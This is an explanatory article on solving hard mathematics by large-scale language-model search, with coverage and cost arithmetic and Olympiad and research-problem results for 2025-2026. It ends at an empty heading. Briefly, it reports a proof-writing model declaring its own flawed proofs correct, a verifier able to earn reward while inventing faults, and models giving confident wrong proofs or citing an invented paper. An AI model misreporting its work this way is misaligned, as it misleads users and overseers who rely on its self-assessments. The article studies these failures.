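# Solving hard mathematics by large-scale language-model search, and whether the solutions show understanding

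## The argument about brute force, and the arithmetic behind it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text based on the words so far, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Mathematicians and AI companies now use such models to search for solutions to hard problems. A model writes many candidate solutions, a person or a program checks them, and the model tries again, sometimes with notes on what went wrong. In July 2025 a model from OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. During 2026 such systems settled research questions that had been open for decades.

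People disagree about what such solutions amount to. The usual sceptical argument, crudely put, has three steps:

1. A language model can reach a correct answer to a hard problem if it produces enough text.
2. Producing that much text costs far more than the insight by which a person would solve the problem.
3. So the answer is a product of brute force and shows no understanding.

Brute force here means trying possibilities without using the problem's structure to rule most of them out. Insight means seeing a feature of the problem that makes most of the search unnecessary.

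Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, holds a view close to the last step of the argument. He prefers the term "artificial general cleverness", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*. Cleverness here means the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised means. These means may be random, rely on raw computing power, or come from the training data, and they can still succeed when strict tests filter out wrong results.

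But Tao does not attribute every success to brute force. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. Tao thought the example "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The mathematician Andrew Blumberg found this kind of result unsurprising. He argued that if a concise counterexample exists and people have missed it because the search is tedious, AI will find it. The newsletter writer benn, who quotes both in *Brute intelligence*, takes a position between theirs, picturing a million scientists in a million labs instead of a million monkeys at typewriters.

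The sceptical argument conflates whether the search works, what it costs, and what a solution shows about the model. The first question is factual and depends on how often attempts succeed and whether anyone can identify the successes. The last is philosophical, and the cost alone cannot answer it. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* points out that a problem at the frontier of research can take a mathematician nine years, and nobody concludes from this that the mathematician understood nothing. A model that had memorised a proof could reproduce it cheaply without understanding it.

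### Tokens, attempts and verifiers

A token is the unit of text, a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. The model picks each token it writes from a fixed list of about 100,000. Companies charge by the token, including for the long stretch of reasoning a model usually writes before its answer.

An attempt is one complete run at a problem, by a single model or a group of agents. An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, so that it can take many steps, use tools and exchange messages with other agents. Because models draw their tokens at random, two attempts at the same problem differ, and one may succeed where the other fails.

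Many attempts are of little use without a verifier, which decides whether a proposed solution is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 school-competition problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts, and for 98.44% with 10,000. They then took away the answer key and had a program choose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a learned scoring model. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because the program often failed to choose the right answer even when the model had produced it. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) explain why voting stalls. With more attempts, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, and where that answer is wrong, further attempts make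 it more likely to win.

In mathematics, the verifier can be a person who reads the proof, another model, or a proof-checking program. In most of the recent work, the program is Lean, a programming language in which people or models write proofs that a computer can check step by step. A Lean proof can omit only steps that the program can fill in by fixed rules, whereas ordinary mathematical prose leaves many steps to the reader. OpenAI's *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (2026) describes Lean as going through a proof line by line.

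The set-up in *CAM-Bench* (2026), a test of applied mathematics in Lean, is typical. The model receives the problem in English, the same statement in Lean, and the surrounding definitions. It must return only the body of the proof, which replaces the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The model cannot change the statement to one that is easier to prove. Lean then accepts or rejects the proof without a human reader. But Lean cannot check whether the statement in the file is the theorem that people had in mind, and this possible mismatch is called the specification gap. If the translation into Lean introduced contradictory assumptions, for example, any conclusion would follow from them and the proof would be worthless.

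How much of the search happens in language varies from case to case. Strictly speaking, a language-only search generates and judges ordinary mathematical prose without a proof checker, calculator or code. OpenAI's description of its 2025 Olympiad result fits this definition. According to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in natural language. A generate-verify-refine loop, in which one model writes solutions, a verifier criticises them, and the model rewrites the best ones, is also language-only if the verifier is a model reading prose.

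An agent that can run code can test a guess on a million small cases before trying to prove it, so part of the search is ordinary computing. An agent with access to web pages, live or stored, can also look up theorems that other people proved. This may save few tokens but still considerably change what the result shows about the model. Agents may also write Lean as they go and use its error messages to repair a proof. Most of the 2026 cases combine several of these aids, so they are not strictly language-only. A final Lean check is different because it happens after the search has ended and gives the model no feedback during it.

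### Why blind search is impossible

Step 1 of the argument is true in its weakest sense. As Brown and colleagues note, any model that assigns some probability to every sequence of tokens will eventually write every proof if it has unlimited attempts. Learning isn't necessary either, since one could try all possible proofs until a correct one turned up, "without ever having to study any math", as *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) puts it. The problem is that these searches would take too long to be practical.

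With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 tokens, the length of a proof that fills a page or two. OpenAI's 2026 run on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, among the largest on record, generated about 10¹¹ tokens, enough for 10⁸ texts of that length. If the run had drawn those texts uniformly at random, its chance of hitting one particular proof would have been 10⁸ in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁹⁹².

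Allowing for the many possible wordings of a proof hardly helps a blind search. If ten different tokens would work at every position, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ acceptable texts, but the chance of success would still be only about 10⁻³⁹⁹². A blind run of this size would produce one success on average only if about 98% of the tokens on the list were acceptable at each position.

Repetition supplies only eight of the 5,000 powers of ten, so the model's learned probabilities must account for almost all of the narrowing. Experiments by Brown and colleagues show this on a small scale. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight models of the Pythia family, some of them larger, solved none of the problems even with 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that this is because Pythia's training data held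 less code.

The count of sequences rules out random typing, but it doesn't refute a critic who means that the system tries one standard technique after another until something fits. Much of the narrowing comes from spelling and grammar, so a model that wrote fluent nonsense about polynomials would already have removed most of those 5,000 powers of ten. We can only learn how the models choose among ideas by looking at real attempts.

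### Search time as time divided by probability

Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff worked out how much a good guess about where to look shortens a search, decades before anyone could apply the result to a language model. Solomonoff explains this clearly in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), which goes back to a 1984 workshop. He starts with a gambling house where every bet has the same large prize, but prices and chances of winning differ. To spend the least before winning, a gambler should place the bets in order of chance of winning per dollar, highest first.

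Now replace the bets with candidate proofs, and the price of each bet with the time t needed to write out and test a proof. The best order is by p/t, where p is the probability that the candidate is correct. A program usually starts with the probabilities but has to discover the times. It can therefore set a time limit and test every candidate whose t/p falls below it. If no proof turns up, it doubles the limit and starts again. Because the probabilities add up to no more than one, a round never takes longer than its limit. Solomonoff gives the total search time as less than 2t/p, where t and p are the values for the proof found. A proof that takes a minute to write and test and has a probability of one in a thousand would turn up within 2,000 minutes.

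Levin had used much the same procedure in 1973, but he did not assume that the probabilities contained everything known about the problem. His guarantee was also weaker, with a constant factor that could be very large. Solomonoff called the ratio of time to probability the "conceptual jump size" of a problem, by analogy with the leaps that people make. Grace Solomonoff quotes the passage in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*.

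Achille and Soatto apply the idea to language models, and they illustrate the difference between brute force and search guided by information with a lock that opens to one string of n binary digits and gives no hint when a guess is wrong. Trying every string takes up to 2ⁿ steps. A program could instead guess the first k digits at random and run through the rest, which takes only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps but succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Time divided by probability is 2ⁿ either way, and only information about the lock can lower it. In their account, the purpose of learning is to reduce the time a solver needs, and the largest possible speed-up, counted in doublings, equals the number of bits of information that the training data share with the solution.

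Achille and Soatto's theory also partly supports the critics. With unlimited computing power and a reliable verifier, a model could solve every checkable problem without having learned anything, which they compare to being a savant. A rising benchmark score may therefore reflect more insight or merely more computing, so they propose measuring success per unit of time or computation instead. If we accept that proposal, step 2 of the sceptical argument is relevant after all, because needing a very large amount of computation to find a solution is some evidence that the search used little structure.

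The ratio also has a practical form. If each attempt stops after a time t, and a fraction F of attempts succeed by then, the expected work for one success is t/F. Ten-minute attempts that succeed 1% of the time take an average of 1,000 minutes per success, while hour-long attempts that succeed 12% of the time take 500. Longer attempts may therefore require less total work, and so may a team of agents that keeps several approaches open and moves effort between them. Achille and Soatto show that sampling one line of reasoning after another, each to its end, is in general not the fastest method.

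### Coverage

Coverage is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct; much of the literature writes it pass@k. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Hence

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1%, coverage is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. For any small p, 1/p attempts give about 63% coverage, and three times as many give about 95%. A fixed number of attempts therefore divides problems rather sharply by their value of p. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) puts coverage after 110 attempts at 10.4% if p is 0.1%, 66.9% if p is 1%, and 99.6% if p is 5%. In practice nobody knows p beforehand, and a handful of failures shows only that p is probably small.

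The formula holds for a single problem, but it gives too high a figure when applied to the average success rate over a set of problems that differ in difficulty. Suppose that a model solves one problem with probability 2% per attempt and never solves another. The average is 1%, so the formula gives 95% after 300 attempts. The correct figure is about 50%, because the model will almost certainly solve the first problem and will never solve the second. Bay and Yearick prove that the formula applied to the average is an upper bound whenever success rates vary between problems. This bound can be far too high. Gemma-2B's average success rate of 0.02% per attempt would give about 86% coverage after 10,000 attempts if all the problems were equally hard, but the measured coverage was 7.1%.

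The correct procedure is to compute the chance of failure for each problem separately and then average the results, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average depends on how many problems have a p close to zero. On any single problem with some chance of success, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But a set may contain so many very hard problems that overall coverage rises only as a power of k, and each further gain then requires multiplying the number of attempts.

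Research mathematics looks like such a set. In January 2026, Tao (2026) put the success rate of AI tools on the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, at about 1–2%. Later results have made that figure out of date. More than 600 problems were open at the time, so it meant roughly six to twelve solutions, which Tao called impressive. Nearly all of them were to the easier problems. If every problem had carried the same 1.5% chance per attempt, 300 attempts at each would have solved almost all of them, but Tao did not think that even the median problem was within reach. A low success rate is still useful to someone who does not mind which problems get solved, and in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao looks forward to work on thousands of problems at once.

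### Cost per success

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and let E be the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success. The search makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and starts over, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E. This gives E = 1/p and an expected cost of c/p. More generally, cost per success is total spending on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of correct solutions.

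Tao argued for this kind of accounting in a July 2025 post, shortly after the Olympiad results. As a technology matures, Tao wrote, attention moves from who first did a task to what it costs each time. Decades of unglamorous work made transatlantic flights affordable, whereas a trip to the Moon still costs tens of billions of dollars. Tao's example for AI is a tool that spends $1,000 of computing on an Olympiad-level problem and succeeds 20% of the time. Each solution then costs an average of $1,000/0.2, or $5,000. Reporting only the successful runs would make the cost look like $1,000.

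The cost varies widely around the average. About one time in five, the first run succeeds and the total is $1,000. About one time in nine, the first ten runs all fail and the total passes $10,000. Tao adds two reasons the true average could be higher. First, failures may be correlated, so that if the tool fails on a problem once, it is likely to fail on it again. Second, checking costs money. If an expert needs $200 worth of time to read every attempt, the average cost per success rises to $6,000. Using Lean as the verifier nearly eliminates this checking cost, though someone must still write the formal statement.

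A model that is weaker on a single attempt can still produce correct solutions at a lower price. Brown and colleagues compared three models, all long since superseded, on 300 faults in real software, using automatic tests to check the repairs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct was the weakest on a single attempt, but each attempt cost 0.72 cents, against 13 cents with GPT-4o and 17 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With five attempts per fault, it repaired 29.62% of the faults, while GPT-4o and Claude, with one attempt each, repaired 24.00% and 26.70%. The price per repair was therefore about 12 cents for DeepSeek, 54 for GPT-4o and 64 for Claude.

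All such calculations need the number of failures, which is often missing. In another post of July 2025, Tao warned that the measured capability of an AI tool can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources it receives and how people report the results. He observed in January 2026 that a company has little reason to disclose that its system failed to solve an open problem. Reported failures also seldom spread widely on social media. Tao therefore commended Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, who had begun to publish the outcome of every attempt by leading models at the Erdős problems, including the many failures.

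## Olympiad proofs written in plain language, 2025 and 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) suits language-only search because contestants hand in ordinary written proofs. They sit two sessions of four and a half hours on consecutive days, with three problems in each. Human experts mark every solution from 0 to 7, for a maximum of 42 points. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point. Remembering known problems is of limited use because the selectors filter out candidate problems that are too similar to them, as Huang and Yang (2025) note in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*.

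### The gold medals of July 2025

In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised geometry solver. OpenAI's 2025 entry was a general-purpose reasoning model that used neither Lean nor a specialised solver. Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown had decided to prepare it only a few months before the contest. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) describes the result. The model worked under the students' conditions, and three former IMO medallists marked its proofs, some of them five to ten pages long. It solved five problems completely and gave no answer to the sixth, scoring 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher, five of them with full marks.

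Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also wrote its proofs in prose and earned the same score. OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind announced its own the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

Neither company disclosed how many tokens its model generated, how many attempts it ran in parallel, or what the computing cost. Hsu told Scientific American that extending the model's thinking time from minutes to hours gave "surprising gains". But the 35 points could have come from one long line of reasoning per problem or from the best of thousands, and the difference matters a great deal for the argument about brute force. The missing sixth answer is more informative, because Wei took it as a sign that the model could tell when it had failed, which would save readers from having to find the error in a wrong proof.

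### Choosing the best of 32 answers

Models that anyone could use did much worse on the same problems. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem, then judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament until one remained. Two human graders marked the winning proof without knowing which model had written it. The team ran the whole procedure four times.

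GPT-5 averaged 16 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3, and the other four models averaged between 2.9 and 7. A bronze medal required 19. GPT-5 earned three quarters of its points on problems 4 and 5, and no model scored on problem 6. One pass through the contest cost about $54 with GPT-5, or $3.40 a point. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $108, or about $8 a point, and Grok 4 cost $132 and earned five points.

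These scores already include a large benefit from selection. One grader looked through some of the raw proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the knockout tournament, which chose among 32 sampled proofs. No model reached a medal even with this selection, partly because a knockout tournament always has a winner, even if all 32 proofs are wrong.

### Verifying and rewriting

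Huang and Yang took three of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, and put each of them through a generate-verify-refine loop without code, web search or other tools. The loop works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of reaching an answer and ask for partial results if it cannot finish.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now instructed to act as a grader, checks the solution step by step and lists the faults. A critical error breaks the argument. A justification gap leaves a step unsupported, although the step may be true.
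4. Optionally, the model reviews the list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model rewrites the solution using the list, and the loop returns to step 3.

The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious faults persist. With each of the three models, it solved five of the six problems, worth 35 points. In the best-of-32 test, GPT-5 had earned 38% of the available points and Gemini 32%. For Grok 4, Huang and Yang quote a baseline of 21%, higher than the 12% calculated from the average in Balunovic and colleagues' paper.

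The MathArena team then tested the loop on a 2025 contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the loop, which moved it from 92nd place to third in a ranking with 434 human participants. This test is stronger evidence than the Olympiad result, because Huang and Yang had published their code before the contest and did not run the evaluation.

The loop succeeded where resampling had failed because it gave the model a new allowance of reasoning tokens and a draft to continue from. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Even a trivial fact can take it a few thousand tokens to prove. If a proof needs 60,000 reasoning tokens, every fresh attempt will run out before the end, whether there are 32 attempts or 3,200. In the coverage formula, p is then close to zero, and repetition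 cannot make up for that.

The criticism also directs further work to the places where the proof fails, while a fresh attempt discards whatever was right in the last one. The loop accepts a proof only if it meets a fixed standard, so it can end without a solution rather than submit the best of 32 failed attempts.

Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure "some number of times" per problem. Without that number, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the loop's design and how much from additional computing. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports a more direct comparison. The model writes its proofs in Lean, so the verifier makes no mistakes about which attempts succeeded. It proved the second problem of IMO 2022 with 8 to 16 attempts, each revised up to 8 to 16 times using Lean's error messages, for a total of 64 to 256 complete proofs. Without revision, the same problem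 took a budget of 8,192 attempts, so revision reduced the number of proofs by a factor of 32 to 128. This result covers only one problem, and some of the reduction came from repairing Lean syntax, which a prose proof doesn't need.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's search

Huang and Yang's verifier was an ordinary model with careful instructions. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model specifically to check proofs. The researchers collected 17,503 problems that call for proofs, had a model write candidate solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more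 likely. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was the verifier's. A verifier that gave 0.5 to a fundamentally flawed proof therefore still received half the maximum reward.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invents the faults it lists. Invented faults don't help a model repair the proof, so the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as the meta-verifier measured it, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

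The verifier then supplied the reward for training the proof-writing model. When this model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore gave 76% of the weight in the reward to the proof and 24% to an honest assessment of it, so that admitting an error earned more reward than hiding it. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced human scoring entirely.

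For the hardest problems, a single final model did both the writing and the checking, in these steps:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each of them 64 times, which makes 4,096 checks in the first round.
2. The program ranks all proofs so far by their average score and selects the best 64.
3. It pairs each selected proof with eight of its checks, drawn at random but with priority for those that report a fault.
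4. The model writes one new version of the proof for each pair. This gives 64 × 8 = 512 new proofs.
5. The new proofs join the pool, and the program returns to step 2. It stops when a proof passes all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds.

If every new proof also receives 64 checks, each later round needs 32,768 checks. A search that runs to the limit would produce about 8,000 proofs and half a million checks for one problem. Nearly all the texts it produces would therefore be checks, though a check is usually shorter than a proof.

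Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks makes up for the weakness of a single check. If the checks are independent, a flawed proof with a 90% chance of passing each one passes all 64 with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. A correct proof with a 99% chance of passing each check passes all 64 with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. The program can still succeed if it rejects some correct proofs, because it keeps producing new versions. But checks by one model are not fully independent, and repeating them does not help if the model cannot detect a certain kind of error at all.

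Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. On IMO 2025, the system solved problems 1 to 5, for 83.3% of the points. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), it solved four of six problems and part of another, for 73.8%. On the 2024 Putnam, the leading contest for North American undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems completely and the last with minor errors, for 118 of 120 points. The best human score was 90. All three sets of problems were public before the paper appeared, so these results are weaker evidence than results from a live contest. For the problems it failed to solve, the model could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs.

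### A small model with the same loop

The loop also works with a model much smaller than DeepSeekMath-V2. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe one such model, SU-01, in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. It has 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which about three billion are active for any one token. They trained it first on 338,000 worked examples, many of which show a model checking or repairing a proof, and then by reinforcement learning, with DeepSeekMath-V2 judging its proofs.

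On IMO 2025, SU-01 scored 21 points when it answered directly and 35 with a version of Huang and Yang's loop. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the loop raised its score from 15 to 35, equal to the top score among 340 human competitors. The size of these gains is a little uncertain because human experts marked the loop's answers, while an automatic grader marked the direct ones.

Li and colleagues also measured the length of each step on the American contest. The median was 106,000 tokens for a first draft, 83,000 for a rewrite and 28,700 for a check. Adding up these medians gives about 1.2 million tokens for a draft with ten rounds of rewriting and checking. A solved problem takes more if several runs fail first.

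SU-01 does best when it can turn a problem into a calculation. It solved geometry problems with coordinates or complex numbers, where a student would usually look for a clever auxiliary line. Its one failure on IMO 2025 was problem 6, in which contestants must find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. SU-01 simplified the problem by rearranging the columns. This keeps one uncovered square in each row and column, but it can cut a tile into pieces, so the number of tiles may change. OpenAI's model, DeepSeekMath-V2 and all six models in the MathArena test also failed on this problem. When so many systems fail on the same problem, their failures are not independent, and more attempts of the same kind are unlikely to help.

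### IMO 2026 and a full account of the computing

AI systems scored the full 42 points at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. The first was dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. InternetUA reports in *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) that Huawei's Celia also scored 42, while only seven of the 666 students did. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules strictly forbade human help during the test. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported that all four scored 42.

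An entry from Nvidia scored lower but is more useful for judging how much computing such a system needs, because *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the computing used and releases the models, code and proofs. The system had no proof checker, tools or internet access. It combined three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one trained further on written examples of proofs and checks, and one given further reinforcement learning.

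In the first round, each of the three versions made 16 attempts with each of eight prompts, which gave 384 proofs per problem. The prompts suggested different strategies, such as proving smaller lemmas first or looking for a counterexample. The two specially trained versions each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements were favourable. If none passed, it took up to 16 of the best proofs, attached up to eight critiques to each and had the three versions write 192 new ones. The process could run for up to eight rounds. At the end, all three versions marked the remaining proofs 16 times each on the Olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, and the proof with the highest average went to the organisers.

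Official graders gave the entry 30 points, one more than the gold-medal threshold. The table shows the computing time used on each problem, in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, here an Nvidia GB200, running for one hour.

| Problem | Points | Tokens until the submitted proof (millions) | All tokens (millions) | All GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.57 | 218 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 227 | 318 | 670 |
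| 3 | 1 | 106 | 641 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 20.4 | 231 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 36.4 | 253 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 312 | 650 | 1,246 |
| Total | 30 | 707 | 2,310 | 4,785 |

The amount of computation per solution depends heavily on how one counts it. The four proofs that earned full marks were ready after a total of 289 million tokens, or 72 million each. But the system finished every round it had begun, and it spent more than half of its tokens on the two problems it failed to solve. Dividing the total computation by the four successes gives about 580 million tokens per solution, eight times the first figure, and 1,200 GPU-hours. The whole run was equivalent to about 530 GPUs running continuously for the nine hours of the contest.

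Problem 2 was much harder for the system than problem 1, needing about 40 times as many tokens before a successful proof appeared. The system produced all four full-mark proofs within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, and the remaining hours of search did not raise the score. The team let the search on problem 6 continue after the deadline. After 8 hours and 25 minutes, and another 610 million tokens, the system found a better proof. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave it four points.

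Moshkov and colleagues also tested how much additional attempts help, using a set of 30 problems. The version with reinforcement learning produced an accepted proof for 13 of them with 128 attempts per problem, and for 14 with 256. In another experiment, the same version used its second 128 attempts to rewrite its best proofs in response to criticism, and the number of problems with an accepted proof rose from 7 to 12. The comparison is not exact, because the second experiment had a stricter test for acceptance and the critiques used additional tokens. Still, a gain of five problems rather than one is a large difference, and it supports the explanation of why Huang and Yang's loop did so well.

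Adding attempts by a different model also helped more than adding attempts by the same one. The earlier test had added another 128 attempts by the same version to the first 128. The team instead added 64 by the version trained on examples, which took almost the same number of tokens. A jury of other companies' models gave the proofs for the 30 problems a total of 159 points out of 210, compared with 139 in the earlier test. With 128 attempts each, the two versions together had accepted proofs for 18 problems. Five of these came only from the version trained on examples, and doubling the other version's attempts produced an accepted proof for just one of the five. A model's training largely determines which problems it can solve, and repeated attempts add to that number only slowly.

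In a sample of 300 difficult proofs, the strict panel of judges accepted about 1% of those that the jury considered wrong, but rejected 81% of those that the jury considered right. The team preferred this balance because the search continues after a wrong rejection but ends after a wrong acceptance. In the contest, the system gave itself about 32 points, two more than the official result, because its judges scored problems 3 and 6 too generously. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Benchmarks* that model judges have substantial biases. For one undergraduate contest, they had the official jury mark a model's solutions without knowing where the solutions came from.

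### Searching in Lean instead

Searching in Lean avoids lenient judges, but the system has to formalise every step. At IMO 2025, human experts translated the problems into Lean for *Seed-Prover*, and a separate geometry program solved problem 2 in two seconds. The two systems had solved four problems by the organisers' deadline, three days after the first exam, and they finished a fifth later. For each of the harder problems, Seed-Prover began by generating about 5,000 conjectures and trying to prove or disprove them. After days of this, it had proved several thousand facts and selected a few hundred for the main proof. Some school-level problems that are fairly easy in prose were among the hardest in Lean, because routine facts about the roots of polynomials are awkward to formalise.

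Its successor, described in ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), first writes a proof in prose, turns it into a Lean outline with several unproved lemmas, and then tries to prove each lemma separately. It solved the same five problems of IMO 2025, the slowest in 16.5 hours, using about 20 Nvidia H20 processor-days per problem. If it used that much on all six problems, the total comes to about 24 processor-days, or 580 hours, per problem solved. The H20 is much slower than the GB200, so the 580 hours are not directly comparable with the 1,200 hours for Nemotron.

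ByteDance also measured how the number of solved problems grows with the amount of computation, using 660 problems from past Putnam competitions. The growth was log-linear, so each doubling of computation added roughly the same number of solutions. Most solutions came within the first few hours, but a few took as long as 53 hours. A critic can fairly say that the last gains on such a curve come from spending more money.

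Training improved the results while reducing the compute used per problem. The first Seed-Prover solved 50.4% of the Putnam problems using 18 H20-days per problem, and version 1.5 solved 87.9% using 10. During version 1.5's reinforcement learning, the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. Over the same period, the average length of an attempt fell from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, and the average number of calls to Lean and other tools fell from about 15 to 10. The better model therefore needed less search, because attempts were shorter (a lower t in Solomonoff's terms) and more likely to succeed (a higher p).

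## Research problems whose proofs only readers and models checked

Olympiad graders start with at least one correct solution, and many people are qualified to grade. A research proof has few qualified readers, and each may need days to check it. Language models now write such proofs faster than those people can read them. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), on ten number-theory problems set for AI systems, calls checking "a central bottleneck".

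### Ten unpublished questions

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, published ten questions from their own research under the name First Proof. They had already solved each question with a proof of about five pages or less, and had meant to keep all the proofs off the internet. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that this matters because models are now so good at searching the literature and translating questions from one form into another that a test with published answers can hardly show whether a model found an existing proof or devised its own.

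Most of the questions are lemmas, small theorems used to prove a larger result. For about a week, until the organisers released their own proofs, anyone could try any model on them, with or without web access. The mathematical ideas had to come from the model. The organisers asked for complete transcripts, but they had no grading scheme and did not consider the ten questions a benchmark.

They also tried the questions on Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, then the best public models. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that the two models together produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. On the sixth question, ChatGPT stated that it had no answer, while Gemini labeled its answer a full proof but became vague where the proof should have ended.

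Both correct answers had close precedents. The ninth question, set by Joe Kileel, is a variant of a theorem he had published with colleagues in 2024. Tammy Kolda, who set the tenth, thought the model's method was better than the official one because it needed less computation, but she then found its main idea in an earlier paper. Some other runs on the ninth question reached the opposite conclusion, so a user without Kileel's knowledge would have had to choose between contradictory answers.

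The wrong proofs took very different amounts of work to expose. In one run on the fifth question, the model attributed the result to a paper it had invented, which a library search would reveal. On the seventh, Shmuel Weinberger could reject a whole family of proofs because a known example has all the properties they used, yet does what they were supposed to prove impossible. On the eighth, Mohammed Abouzaid knew the argument must have a gap because nothing in it showed that the choices made at the corners and edges of a surface were compatible, but finding the false step still took a careful reading.

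OpenAI tried the same questions with an unreleased model still in training, and posted its proofs on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the six for questions 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to five, because the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians had persuaded the company that its proof for question 2 was wrong.

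Even the remaining five involved human help. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and for some questions chose the best of a few attempts by hand. The result may reflect training as well as repeated attempts. James Lee, a researcher at the company, said that an early version of the model solved questions 9 and 10, and that it solved at least three more as training went on. If so, training raised the model's chance of success per attempt on questions it previously could not solve.

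### Two rounds with referees

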